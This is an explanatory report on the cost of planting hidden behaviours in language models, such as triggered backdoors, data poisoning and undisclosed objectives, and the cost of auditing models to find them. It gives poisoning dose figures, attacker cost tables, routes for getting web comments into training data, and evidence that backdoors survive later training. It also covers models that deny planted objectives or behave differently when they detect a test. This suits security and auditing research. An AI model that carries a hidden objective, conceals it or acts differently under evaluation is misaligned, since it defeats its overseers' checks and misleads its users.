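# The cost of hiding a behaviour in an AI model and the cost of finding it

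## What it means to hide a behaviour and to find it, and how to count the cost

A hidden behaviour is anything an AI model does under some conditions that its ordinary tests do not reveal. The person who hides it may be the developer, an employee acting alone, or an outsider who slips text into the training data. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, trace the subject back to image classifiers. Researchers built a network that did well on its test pictures but misread a stop sign whenever a simple visual mark appeared on it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were vulnerable to the same kind of tampering, and they offer far more places to hide a behaviour because people can send them so many different texts.

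An auditor is anyone who examines a finished model for hidden behaviours, whether they work inside or outside the company that made it. Auditing and tampering both cost money, though tampering often costs much less. Comparing the two costs takes care, because people use "finding" to mean quite different achievements, and because different people often pay for hiding and for finding.

### Backdoors, triggers and hidden objectives

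A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models for auditors to practise on. One of them refuses when a user asks how to inflate the popularity of online content artificially, but starts giving advice when the same question ends in "pls".

The trigger in that case is three letters long, but a trigger can also be a phrase, a topic or a whole situation. Some models in the same collection react to the words "the year is 2027", and others to prompts in Gen-Z slang. One gives a neutral account of wind power but describes Tesla's owner negatively when asked about the company's factories. That question looks ordinary, so an auditor who searches for strange strings of characters will not find it.

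Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model to switch from English to German when a prompt contained a trigger. If the model answers 95 of 100 triggered prompts in German, the attack success rate is 95%. The rate means little alone, since a model that always wrote German would score 100%. So they also measured how often the model stayed in English when the prompt had no trigger, and when it had a string that merely resembled the trigger.

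A hidden objective is a goal the model pursues without disclosing it, with or without a trigger. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 concerning behaviours, then trained it not to confess. One of these behaviours is secret loyalty. A model secretly loyal to a country might slant its advice on trade policy towards that country, and deny the bias if asked. Other behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, are easier to catch because they show up in ordinary answers. They count as hidden only because the model will not admit to them.

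### Four things "finding" can mean

The weakest form of detection is to flag a model as suspect. The TrojAI contractors built detectors that do this by taking in a model and returning a probability that someone has tampered with it. In a companion post to their paper, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that their backdoored models were easy to recognise as "weird". Many random tokens, not just the planted one, worked as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model past its refusals), and scores on a truthfulness test fell by as much as about 7.5 points or rose by as much as 10. These backdoors were crude, though, and a careful attacker would leave fewer signs. False alarms are the other difficulty. According to Reese and colleagues, detectors throughout the programme kept flagging ordinary training errors as sabotage.

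It is harder to say what the behaviour is. Sheshadri and colleagues gave this job to an AI agent, which questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten matched the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58% with the best extra tool. This test is generous, because a developer given ten guesses, at least nine of them wrong, would still have to work out which one, if any, is right.

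Recovering the trigger is even harder, and an auditor who knows exactly what the behaviour is can still fail to do it. Working backwards from a model to an input that sets off its backdoor is usually called trigger inversion. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods that adjust a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves. All three produced general-purpose jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A simple look-up, which tries candidate tokens one at a time and ranks them by attack success rate, did recover the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. However, the researchers had already put the trigger in the pool of candidates, which a real auditor facing an unknown six-word phrase could not do.

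The most demanding claim is a certificate that a model has no hidden behaviours. Reese and colleagues say that false negatives are always possible, so a search that finds nothing doesn't prove there is nothing to find. Hughes and colleagues point out that putting "Respond Spanish:" before a text makes a model answer in Spanish, which is mechanically not so different from a backdoor. Nobody objects to that behaviour, so any certificate has to name the behaviours and the kinds of trigger it rules out, and it doesn't cover any others.

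This order of difficulty is a rule of thumb, and an auditor can sometimes find part of the trigger before knowing the behaviour. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic that identifies one token of the trigger from the model's weights, without running the model. It succeeded on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, but on 0 of 16 when the attacker knew the method and trained the model to evade it.

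### What the auditor has to work with

Black-box access lets an investigator only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets them read the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts, also called parameters) and its internal activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing an input. White-box access allows more methods but does not guarantee better results. The agent in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests did best with black-box tools, especially those in which a helper model wrote many varied prompts for it.

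An auditor with the training data could search it for the planted text. Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor lacks this data, which seems right for the cases that matter most, because an attacker can delete the evidence after training and an outside auditor may never have had the data.

A reference model is a model believed to be clean, which the auditor compares with the suspect model. When someone makes a backdoored model by fine-tuning a public one (training it a little further on new examples), the auditor can subtract the original and inspect what changed. Reese and colleagues found detection so much easier this way that the test team trained its models from scratch wherever it could, to prevent the contractors from using this method. A company auditing its own model might use an earlier saved copy as the reference, provided the tampering happened after that copy was saved.

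A hidden behaviour is also easier to find if the auditor knows what to look for. Hughes and colleagues claim that defence against a good backdoor is impossible without this knowledge. Their claim is about backdoors that leave no trace until the trigger arrives, and it is close to true for an auditor who works by sending prompts. If the auditor knows the worry is "complies with harmful requests", every output can be scored automatically. Otherwise, the auditor has to read millions of outputs and hope that something looks wrong. The claim is too strong as a general statement about hidden behaviours, because the *AuditBench* agent did not know which behaviour it was looking for, and the weight-reading statistic can be used without knowing that a backdoor exists.

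Computing power and access to the model can partly substitute for each other, so an auditor's budget is hard to judge unless we also know what the auditor is allowed to see.

### Counting operations

The common unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the number of FLOPs per token depends on the model's number of parameters, N.

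To run the model, the computer multiplies each parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running sum. That is two operations per parameter, so about 2N FLOP per token. Training does the same forward pass and then a backward pass, which works out how the model's error would change if each value were slightly different. The backward pass needs one set of such figures for the weights and another for the inputs to each layer, and each set costs as much as the forward pass. That adds 4N, for a total of about 6N per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used these figures, and *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, derives the same factors. In short:

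- running cost ≈ 2 × N × tokens read or written
- training cost ≈ 6 × N × training tokens

The breakdown helps estimate how much compute an audit method needs. Sending prompts takes 2N FLOPs per token. Trigger inversion that computes gradients for the input but not for the weights needs only half of the backward pass, so it takes about 4N FLOPs per token in total.

The rules leave out the computation that relates each token to all the others, which grows with the length of the text. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, from the guide How To Scale Your Model, estimates that this computation equals all the rest at about 64,000 tokens in a model with an internal width of about 8,000. Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so for them N should be the number in use.

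The figures below use one example model so that they can be compared. It has 100 billion parameters, all used on every token, and is trained on 2 trillion tokens of text. That is 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Souly and colleagues used as their standard. Training it takes 6 × 100 billion × 2 trillion = 1.2e24 FLOP, where 1.2e24 means 1.2 × 10²⁴.

Suppose an auditor reads or writes 1 billion tokens with this model, which is a million exchanges of a thousand tokens each. This takes 2 × 100 billion × 1 billion = 2e20 FLOP, or about 0.017% of the training compute. N appears in both formulas and cancels, so the share is the audit tokens divided by three times the training tokens.

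### Turning operations into money

Nvidia's H100 is an older data-centre chip, but its rental market is well documented. A reference sheet titled *VRAM Estimation* lists its peak speed as about 900 trillion operations per second in the number format that language models commonly use. Real jobs never reach that peak, so if we assume they run at 40% of it, an H100 performs about 1.3e18 FLOP an hour.

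EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions put the price of renting an H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was $3.53.

| Work on the running example | FLOP | H100-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing 1 billion tokens | 2e20 | 154 | $420 | $545 |
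| An audit using 1% of training compute | 1.2e22 | 9,300 | $25,000 | $33,000 |
| Training the model | 1.2e24 | 926,000 | $2.5 million | $3.3 million |

The 40% is an assumption, and it is probably too high for audits that make the model write a lot. Producing text one token at a time tends to leave a chip idle while it waits for data from memory, whereas reading a long text keeps it busy. At 10% of peak, the billion tokens would cost about $1,700. Newer chips lower the cost. The same reference sheet lists Nvidia's B200 at 2,250 trillion operations per second, and SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists its rental price as $3.68 an hour for April 2026. At 40% of peak, the billion tokens would cost about $230 on that chip.

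Prices also change, so a budget in FLOP will stay useful longer than one in dollars. SemiAnalysis put the H100's price at a steady $2.79 to $2.90 from July 2025 to March 2026, but The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden glut in late November 2026.

### What compute leaves out

At $420 for a million test exchanges, computing power will often be the cheap part of an audit. Someone has to design the tests, read the results and investigate false alarms, and a day of a specialist's time can easily cost more than the computing. Access also costs money, because lawyers have to negotiate it and the developer has to set up a secure way for outsiders to handle the weights. Somebody also has to invent a method that works before the audit can begin.

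TrojAI gives a sense of that last item. The programme started in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. Its test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, so that contractors could develop and test detectors. Running a finished detector was inexpensive by comparison, since each one ran on a machine with a single GPU, the type of chip priced above. The programme did not produce a method for every kind of model. Only 194 of the 19,264 were large language models, the biggest with 9 billion parameters, and Reese and colleagues say that moving a technique from one domain to another took the teams significant work.

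So a budget needs separate lines for one-off costs and per-model costs. If a method costs F to develop and v to apply, and auditors use it on m models, each audit costs F/m + v. If development cost $2 million, an invented figure, spreading it over four frontier models would add $500,000 to each audit, far more than the $420 of compute. Spreading it over 2,000 models on a public download site would add only $1,000 to each. Attackers have one-off costs too, but once somebody publishes a working attack, the next attacker gets the research for free.

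The cost ratio is the cost of finding a hidden behaviour divided by the cost of inserting it, both in the same unit. It depends heavily on whose costs are counted. Suppose an outsider plants 250 poisoned documents (training texts written to teach the model a hidden behaviour), which was enough in Souly and colleagues' experiments and comes to about 420,000 tokens. Training the running example on those tokens takes 2.5e17 FLOP, or roughly 50 cents of computing. If a billion-token audit finds the backdoor, the cost ratio is about 800. But the developer unknowingly paid the 50 cents. The attacker spent some hours writing and posting the documents but nothing on computing, so the ratio is undefined if only the attacker's computing is counted. If the developer inserted the behaviour instead, counting the entire training run as the cost of insertion would give a ratio of 1 to 6,000. That would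 be misleading because the developer wanted the model anyway, so the extra cost of adding the behaviour is the fairer figure.

The cost of finding is also easy to miscount. An attacker pays only for the models attacked, but an auditor also pays to search clean models and for searches that miss a backdoor. If one model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the audit catches half of those, auditors will examine 2,000 models on average for each backdoor they find. At $420 per audit, each find costs $840,000 in compute, excluding salaries.

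## What it costs to insert a hidden behaviour

How much effort it takes to insert a hidden behaviour depends mostly on what the attacker can access. An outsider can only publish text and hope that a developer collects it for training. Someone who downloads a model with public weights can fine-tune and republish it. An insider at the developer can change the training data directly, on the employer's computers. All three can use poisoned documents, so the first question is how many documents an attack takes.

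### How many poisoned documents it takes

Researchers used to measure poison as a percentage of the training data. Large models looked fairly safe by that measure, because to poison 0.1% of 2 trillion tokens an attacker would have to insert 2 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues tested whether the percentage determines if an attack succeeds. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. In each of these eight set-ups, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

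The researchers planted a simple behaviour, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger and writes normally otherwise. They measured the effect by the rise in perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and judged that a rise of 50 meant the text was visibly damaged. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 were too few for the attack to work at any size. The models learned the backdoor after training on about the same number of poisoned documents, although the largest had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

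The 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens, made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data and 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's. The attack worked on both models, even though the share was 22 times smaller in the larger one.

Gibberish might be a special case, so the team also planted the English-to-German backdoor in a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples in total when the team packed many of them into the same batch, the group of texts a model learns from in one step. They guess that a model has to take a certain number of separate learning steps on poisoned examples, however many each step contains.

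In the running example, the same 420,000 tokens are 0.000021% of the data, or one token in 4.8 million. As calculated earlier, training on them takes 2.5e17 FLOP, which costs the victim 50 cents.

Applying the result to the running example, a model with 100 billion parameters, extrapolates well beyond the evidence. The largest model tested was about an eighth that size, and developers of the biggest models also use far more data and more elaborate training. The flat trend from 600 million to 13 billion parameters is a good reason to expect that a small number of poisoned documents would suffice at 100 billion, but it doesn't establish that the number is still 250.

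### A theory of why so little is enough

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates what an attacker needs to insert a backdoor in a model small enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that sorts points into two classes. The attacker shifts a fraction π of one class by a distance α and mislabels those points. The shift is the trigger, and α is its strength. The attacker wants both π and α to be small, partly because a stronger trigger is easier to notice. For each π, what the paper calls the budget curve gives the smallest α that achieves the attacker's desired success rate.

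The curve depends on whether the neuron can learn features, meaning whether training can change what it responds to. If it can't, training only adjusts the weights it puts on fixed measurements. The poison then shifts those weights by an amount proportional to π × α. The trigger moves an input a distance α in the direction of that shift, so the total effect is proportional to π × α².

A neuron that learns features develops a trigger detector instead. The detector responds to the square of the trigger's strength, and its sensitivity is itself proportional to π × α², so the total effect is proportional to π × α⁴. Holding the effect constant gives the two budget curves:

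- without feature learning: α ∝ π^(−1/2)
- with feature learning: α ∝ π^(−1/4)

If an attacker cuts the poison from 1% of the data to 0.01%, a hundredfold reduction, the trigger must become 100^(1/2) = 10 times stronger without feature learning, but only 100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2 times stronger with it. Modern networks do learn features, so an auditor who relied on the formula without feature learning would greatly overestimate how conspicuous a trigger rare poison needs. Accuracy on clean inputs is little help to the auditor, because in both cases it changes only in proportion to π², the square of the poisoned fraction.

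Seddik and Seddik checked the formulas on synthetic data and on data modelled on three image collections, and measured exponents close to −1/2 and −1/4. On handwritten digits, with 1% of the data poisoned and the same trigger, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% of the time without it.

They offer this as a mechanism behind Souly and colleagues' result, but it explains only part of it. When the poisoned share fell by a factor of 22, the feature-learning formula would have required a trigger about 2.2 times stronger, but Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout. The theory also assumes unlimited data, so it uses the fraction of documents that are poisoned rather than their number, and it is unclear what the "strength" of a word or phrase would be. The theory makes it less surprising that attacks can work with little poisoned data, but it can't be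 used to estimate how much an attack on a language model would need.

### The outsider has to get the text in

A language model can write 250 documents in minutes. Getting a developer to train on them is the hard part, and in most poisoning experiments the researchers skip it by adding the documents to the training data themselves.

In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two large image datasets, because the datasets still pointed to expired web domains that were for sale. With $1,000, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.02% of any of the ten datasets they examined. These prices applied to images and are now mainly historical, because the maintainers of six of the datasets have since adopted the checks that Carlini and colleagues recommended.

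For text, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment left on a random web page would end up in a training set. They simulated this on stored copies of pages to avoid harming live sites. They detected comment sections on 3.4% of pages. On those pages, the comment survived plain-text extraction 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived then passed developers' filters for low-quality text. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of about 0.13% per attempt. An outsider who wants 250 poisoned documents in the training set would therefore need about 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013). Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million and think automated posting could make that many attempts.

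That may understate the attacker's difficulty. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, whereas Souly and colleagues' documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the number of poisoned tokens matters more than the number of documents, the outsider needs about 8,400 comments and 6.5 million attempts. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this removed gibberish poison, the type that worked with 250 documents. When comments simply made false claims, about two-thirds of the claims survived.

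The outsider also can't see whether the text got into the training data, doesn't know the developer's training settings, and may wait a long time for the finished model.

### Fine-tuning an open model and republishing it

Someone who fine-tunes a model controls all the data and can test the result before releasing it. They also need only a small number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. When they planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 90 poisoned examples were enough for an attack success rate above 80% at every dataset size. According to the curves they fitted to the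 two models, a hundredfold increase in clean data requires only about three to five more poisoned examples, though they warn that other formulas could fit the same results.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives a similar number. The training set had 24,500 examples, of which 4,500 taught the model to refuse harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of those refusals, or 90 examples, produced an attack success rate above 90%, and the model still refused almost every harmful request that lacked the trigger.

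An attacker may need far more than 90 poisoned examples. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to answer someone called Michael in German. Among 100,000 clean examples, 500 poisoned ones worked and 400 did not. Adding clean data weakened the attack when there were only 500 poisoned examples. With 1,500, the highest rate of the planted behaviour in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with up to 400,000 clean examples. There seems to be a threshold that varies with the behaviour and the training settings, and dilution seems to matter much less well above it. A fine-tuner who falls short can add more poisoned examples and try again.

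Here the attacker does pay for the computing, but it is cheap. Assuming the 24,500 examples average 500 tokens each, fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters on them once takes about 6e17 FLOP. That is half an hour on one H100, which costs a little over a dollar. For the running example, it takes 7.4e18 FLOP, or about six hours and $16. Someone who can alter a model's weights can avoid even this cost. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a backdoor that needed no retraining.

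Persuading people to use the model takes more effort than inserting the behaviour. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post on Microsoft's security blog, treats poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model) as a supply-chain risk for coding agents. An attacker using this route needs a model that people want and an account they trust. Both take time to build, and the effort involved is hard to quantify.

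### The insider pays in labour and risk

An insider can add text to the training data after the filters have run, so they don't face an outsider's difficulty in getting it there. An insider also knows how the developer will train the model afterwards and, unlike someone who republishes a modified model, doesn't have to persuade people to use it.

Computing costs hardly limit an insider. Suppose one poisons 0.1% of the running example's data, nearly 5,000 times the dose that Souly and colleagues needed. Training on those 2 billion tokens takes 1.2e21 FLOP and accounts for about $2,500 of the run's $2.5 million cost. If the poisoned text replaces clean text, the total bill does not change, so nobody will find the attack by looking at spending. The insider is limited more by the time the work takes and the risk of being exposed by a colleague or through an access log. In theory, a sufficiently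 skilled insider might plant a provably undetectable backdoor.

### Keeping the model's abilities intact

Users will abandon a model that has become noticeably worse, so the attacker has to preserve its general performance. Small doses of poison have almost no effect on it. Souly and colleagues compared a poisoned 6.9-billion-parameter model with the clean model on eight standard tests, using their own clean-model scores for seven of them, and no score differed by more than one percentage point.

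Fine-tuning needs more care. When the same team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, its score on an easy science test fell from 95% to 75%. Fine-tuning it on 1,000 unpoisoned examples instead lowered the score to 50%. The damage came from the narrow training set, so a republisher who wants a convincing model has to collect good ordinary examples as well as poisoned ones. Crude backdoors can also have other side effects that reveal them, such as the accidental jailbreaks described earlier.

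However, an attacker can't keep adding poison without damaging the model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on data with a known share of corrupted tokens and measured how much worse they became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both constants were higher for larger models compared at a matched stage of training. This damage limits attackers who rely on large amounts of poison, but the results are of little use for judging a 250-document attack, because the researchers deliberately used larger shares than a backdoor needs and their poison had no particular target.

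### Surviving the developer's later training

After pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, developers train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests before they release it. A backdoor planted during pretraining has to survive this later training, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed.

The best-known result comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors and then put them through standard safety training. The backdoors persisted, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned privately before answering, so a developer can't assume safety training will remove a backdoor. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers, was the most effective treatment. But the backdoors were inserted by fine-tuning, so the result mostly concerns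 insiders and doesn't show whether a backdoor that an outsider planted through web text would last as long.

Later experiments found backdoors that were much easier to remove:

- Souly and colleagues kept training their German-switching model on clean text, and the attack success rate slowly declined. With fine-tuned Llama models, about 100,000 clean examples brought it close to zero.
- They also fine-tuned backdoored versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack success rate to below 30%.
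- In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, deactivated the backdoor that 90 examples had planted.

The second result makes removing a backdoor look easier than it would usually be, because those 100 examples trained the model against the exact behaviour the attacker had planted. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would need some luck to choose such examples.

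*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that survived later training on clean data. The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer. The hidden behaviour was to run a command chosen by the attacker. In the 4-billion-parameter agent, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from its score. A prompt counted as a success if the agent issued the command in at least one of 32 attempts. In a single attempt, it did so about half the time. Poisoning did not reduce general ability, as the average benchmark score was 58.5% for poisoned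 models and 58.3% for the clean one.

One explanation for the disagreement is that later training removes a backdoor when that training directly exercises the planted behaviour. Safety training includes many harmful requests, so it works against a backdoor that makes the model comply with them, but it rarely includes the situation that triggers a rogue command. In an earlier study by Zhang and colleagues (2024), gibberish backdoors survived later training but jailbreak backdoors mostly did not, which fits this explanation. The explanation is tentative, and Hubinger and colleagues' results do not fit it easily because their backdoors survived safety training.

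It is also unclear whether a larger model helps the attacker. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attack success rate rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest. Graf and colleagues found the reverse when they planted a preference for one company over a rival. After fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted bias, while models with 709 million parameters or more kept under 15%. The two teams planted different behaviours and measured them differently, and all of these models are tiny by current standards.

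### More complicated behaviours cost more

Producing gibberish is about the easiest behaviour to teach a model. When Hu and colleagues tried to insert their command-running backdoor with 250 documents, the attack success rate was 0% at all three model sizes.

The comparison with Souly and colleagues is a little unfair, because Hu and colleagues' documents were only about 200 tokens long. Their run with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, is closer to the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues, and its rate in the 4-billion-parameter agent was 1.4%. The 92.7% result took about 500,000 documents and 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many tokens as Souly and colleagues used. It also required a trigger that turns up naturally in users' requests. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the rate was 10.5%.

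Nobody yet knows whether an attacker planting this kind of behaviour needs a fixed number of documents or a fixed share of the data. Hu and colleagues tried 50,000 documents with the rare string at each model size, and the attack succeeded 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of the time, from the smallest model to the largest. They did only one run per size, which is too few to find a trend in results that vary this much.

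In *PoisonForge* (2026), which tested 12 models with the poison fixed at 1% of the data, attack success fell steadily as the target output got longer. The command that Hu and colleagues planted was short and always the same, so they did not show that poisoned web text can plant a more flexible behaviour, such as adding subtle flaws that a coding agent adapts to each program it edits.

An attacker planning something difficult will want to rehearse it. Pretraining one of Hu and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models took 16 H200 chips four and a half days, or 1,728 chip-hours. Even at the H100's price of $2.74 an hour, one attempt on a small model like this would cost about $4,700. A successful rehearsal also wouldn't guarantee success on a large model.

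Hidden objectives that need no trigger cost even more to insert, mostly in labour. One research team estimated that it spent 8 to 12 person-months building a realistic example for auditors to practise on. About 30% of that probably went into building and testing a training technique. The team estimated that another model of similar quality would take 1.5 to 3 person-months. The saving is larger than that 30%, so much of the original time must have gone into learning what works. At an assumed $20,000 per person-month, the first model cost $160,000 to $240,000 and a second would cost $30,000 to $60,000.

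An attacker might be able to do less work than the researchers, who needed a model that would test auditors fairly. The attacker's model only has to work and go unnoticed. But an attacker would probably also want the objective to survive further training, and ensuring that could take as much work as the attacker had saved.

### Prices by type of attacker

The table below applies these results to the running example. It uses the same $20,000 per person-month, or about $1,000 a day. It also uses two more invented figures: a tenth of a cent for each attempt to post a comment, and three days' work for an attacker who controls the training data and plants a backdoor. The computing column covers only training on the poisoned text, except for the fine-tuner, who pays for the whole fine-tuning run.

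| Attacker and behaviour | Attacker's own costs | Computing | Who pays for computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider, gibberish after a trigger | 190,000 posting attempts, $190 | $0.50 | Developer |
| Outsider, running a rogue command | 385 million posting attempts, $385,000 | $130 | Developer |
| Fine-tuner, complying with harmful requests | Three days' work, $3,000, plus attracting users | $16 | Attacker |
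| Insider, running a rogue command | Three days' work, $3,000, plus the risk of exposure | $130 to $2,500 | Employer |
| Insider or fine-tuner, first hidden objective | 8 to 12 person-months, $160,000 to $240,000 | Not estimated | Employer or attacker |
| Insider or fine-tuner, repeat of a hidden objective | 1.5 to 3 person-months, $30,000 to $60,000 | Not estimated | Employer or attacker |

The estimates in the rogue-command rows are the least certain, because they are based on a result from a model with 4 billion parameters and applied to one 25 times larger. The outsider's estimate also assumes that 500,000 documents would still be enough. If the attack instead needs 0.1% of the data, the outsider would have to place 10 million documents, which would take 7.7 billion attempts and cost $7.7 million. The same change would raise the insider's computing bill, which the employer pays, from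 $130 to $2,500.

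## What it costs to find one by testing prompts

The simplest audit is to send the model many prompts and read its answers. Anyone who can use the model can do this, and the cost depends mainly on how rarely the behaviour appears.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on a fraction p of the prompts an auditor might send. One random prompt misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent prompts all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pn). An auditor who will accept a chance d of missing the behaviour altogether therefore needs about this many prompts:

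n ≈ ln(1/d) / p

For 95% confidence, d is 0.05 and ln(1/d) is about 3, so the auditor needs about 3/p prompts, or about 4.6/p for 99% confidence. The same reasoning applies to any rare output. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses it to calculate how many samples are needed to see a model produce a near-copy of a text it was trained on.

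If the behaviour appears once in a million prompts, the auditor needs 3 million prompts. At 1,000 tokens each, running them takes 6e20 FLOP on the running example, or 0.05% of its training compute. This costs about $1,260 at $2.74 per H100-hour.

Checking the answers costs more than producing them. If a second model of the same size reads every exchange, the computing bill roughly doubles. If this grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, it would raise about 3,000 false alarms over 3 million harmless answers. At five minutes each, a person would need 250 hours to dismiss them, which would cost about $31,000 at $1,000 per eight-hour day.

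### A sampling audit in practice

OpenAI now does something like this before it releases a model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, and has the new model rewrite the last reply. Other models then grade the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour and look for new ones.

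After GPT-5.4 came out, the team also audited about 700,000 of its real replies and calculated the rarest new kind of misbehaviour they could expect to catch. They assumed that they would notice a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. Under those assumptions, the limit was about 1 in 35,000 replies. The basic formula, which requires only one appearance of one behaviour, would have given 1 in 233,000. An auditor who has to see a one-in-a-million behaviour ten times before recognising it needs about 15.7 million prompts for 95% confidence, compared with the 3 million needed to see it once.

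OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5, but its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the test set-up and the live product, which more prompts would not have fixed.

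Outside auditors don't have ChatGPT's logs, but they can replay public conversations. When the team tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. This seems accurate enough for a rough estimate of common misbehaviour. For rare behaviours, the number of conversations is a tighter limit, since an auditor with 100,000 prompts can only expect to find a behaviour that appears at least once in about 33,000.

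### What zero hits shows

An auditor who sends n prompts and never sees the behaviour can be 95% confident that its rate p is below 3/n. This holds only for prompts like the ones in the sample, because p depends on the prompts as well as on the model.

Replaying user conversations is a good way to find the backdoor that reacts to "pls", because ordinary users often type it. A secret six-word phrase may never appear in those conversations, since its rate in ordinary traffic could be 1 in 10²⁰, yet an attacker who knows the phrase can trigger the behaviour almost every time. Finding nothing is therefore good evidence that users will rarely trigger the behaviour by accident, but very weak evidence that nobody can trigger it on purpose.

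The model might also behave differently when there are signs of a test. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from every type of conventional evaluation as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed conversations. A model trained to misbehave only when nothing suggested a test would almost never do so in conventional evaluations, however many prompts they contained.

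The number of prompts is also small compared with real use. People were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. At that rate, users send three million prompts in less than two minutes, and a one-in-a-million behaviour would appear 2,500 times a day.

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs about once a day across all users, an auditor has to test about as many prompts as users send in three days. At ChatGPT's scale that is 7.5 billion prompts, which would take 1.5e24 FLOP on the running example and cost about $3.2 million, more than it cost to train the model. For a product that receives a million messages a day, the auditor would need only 3 million prompts, so a regulator can't judge whether a sampling audit is large enough without knowing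 how much people will use the model.

### Trying every possible trigger

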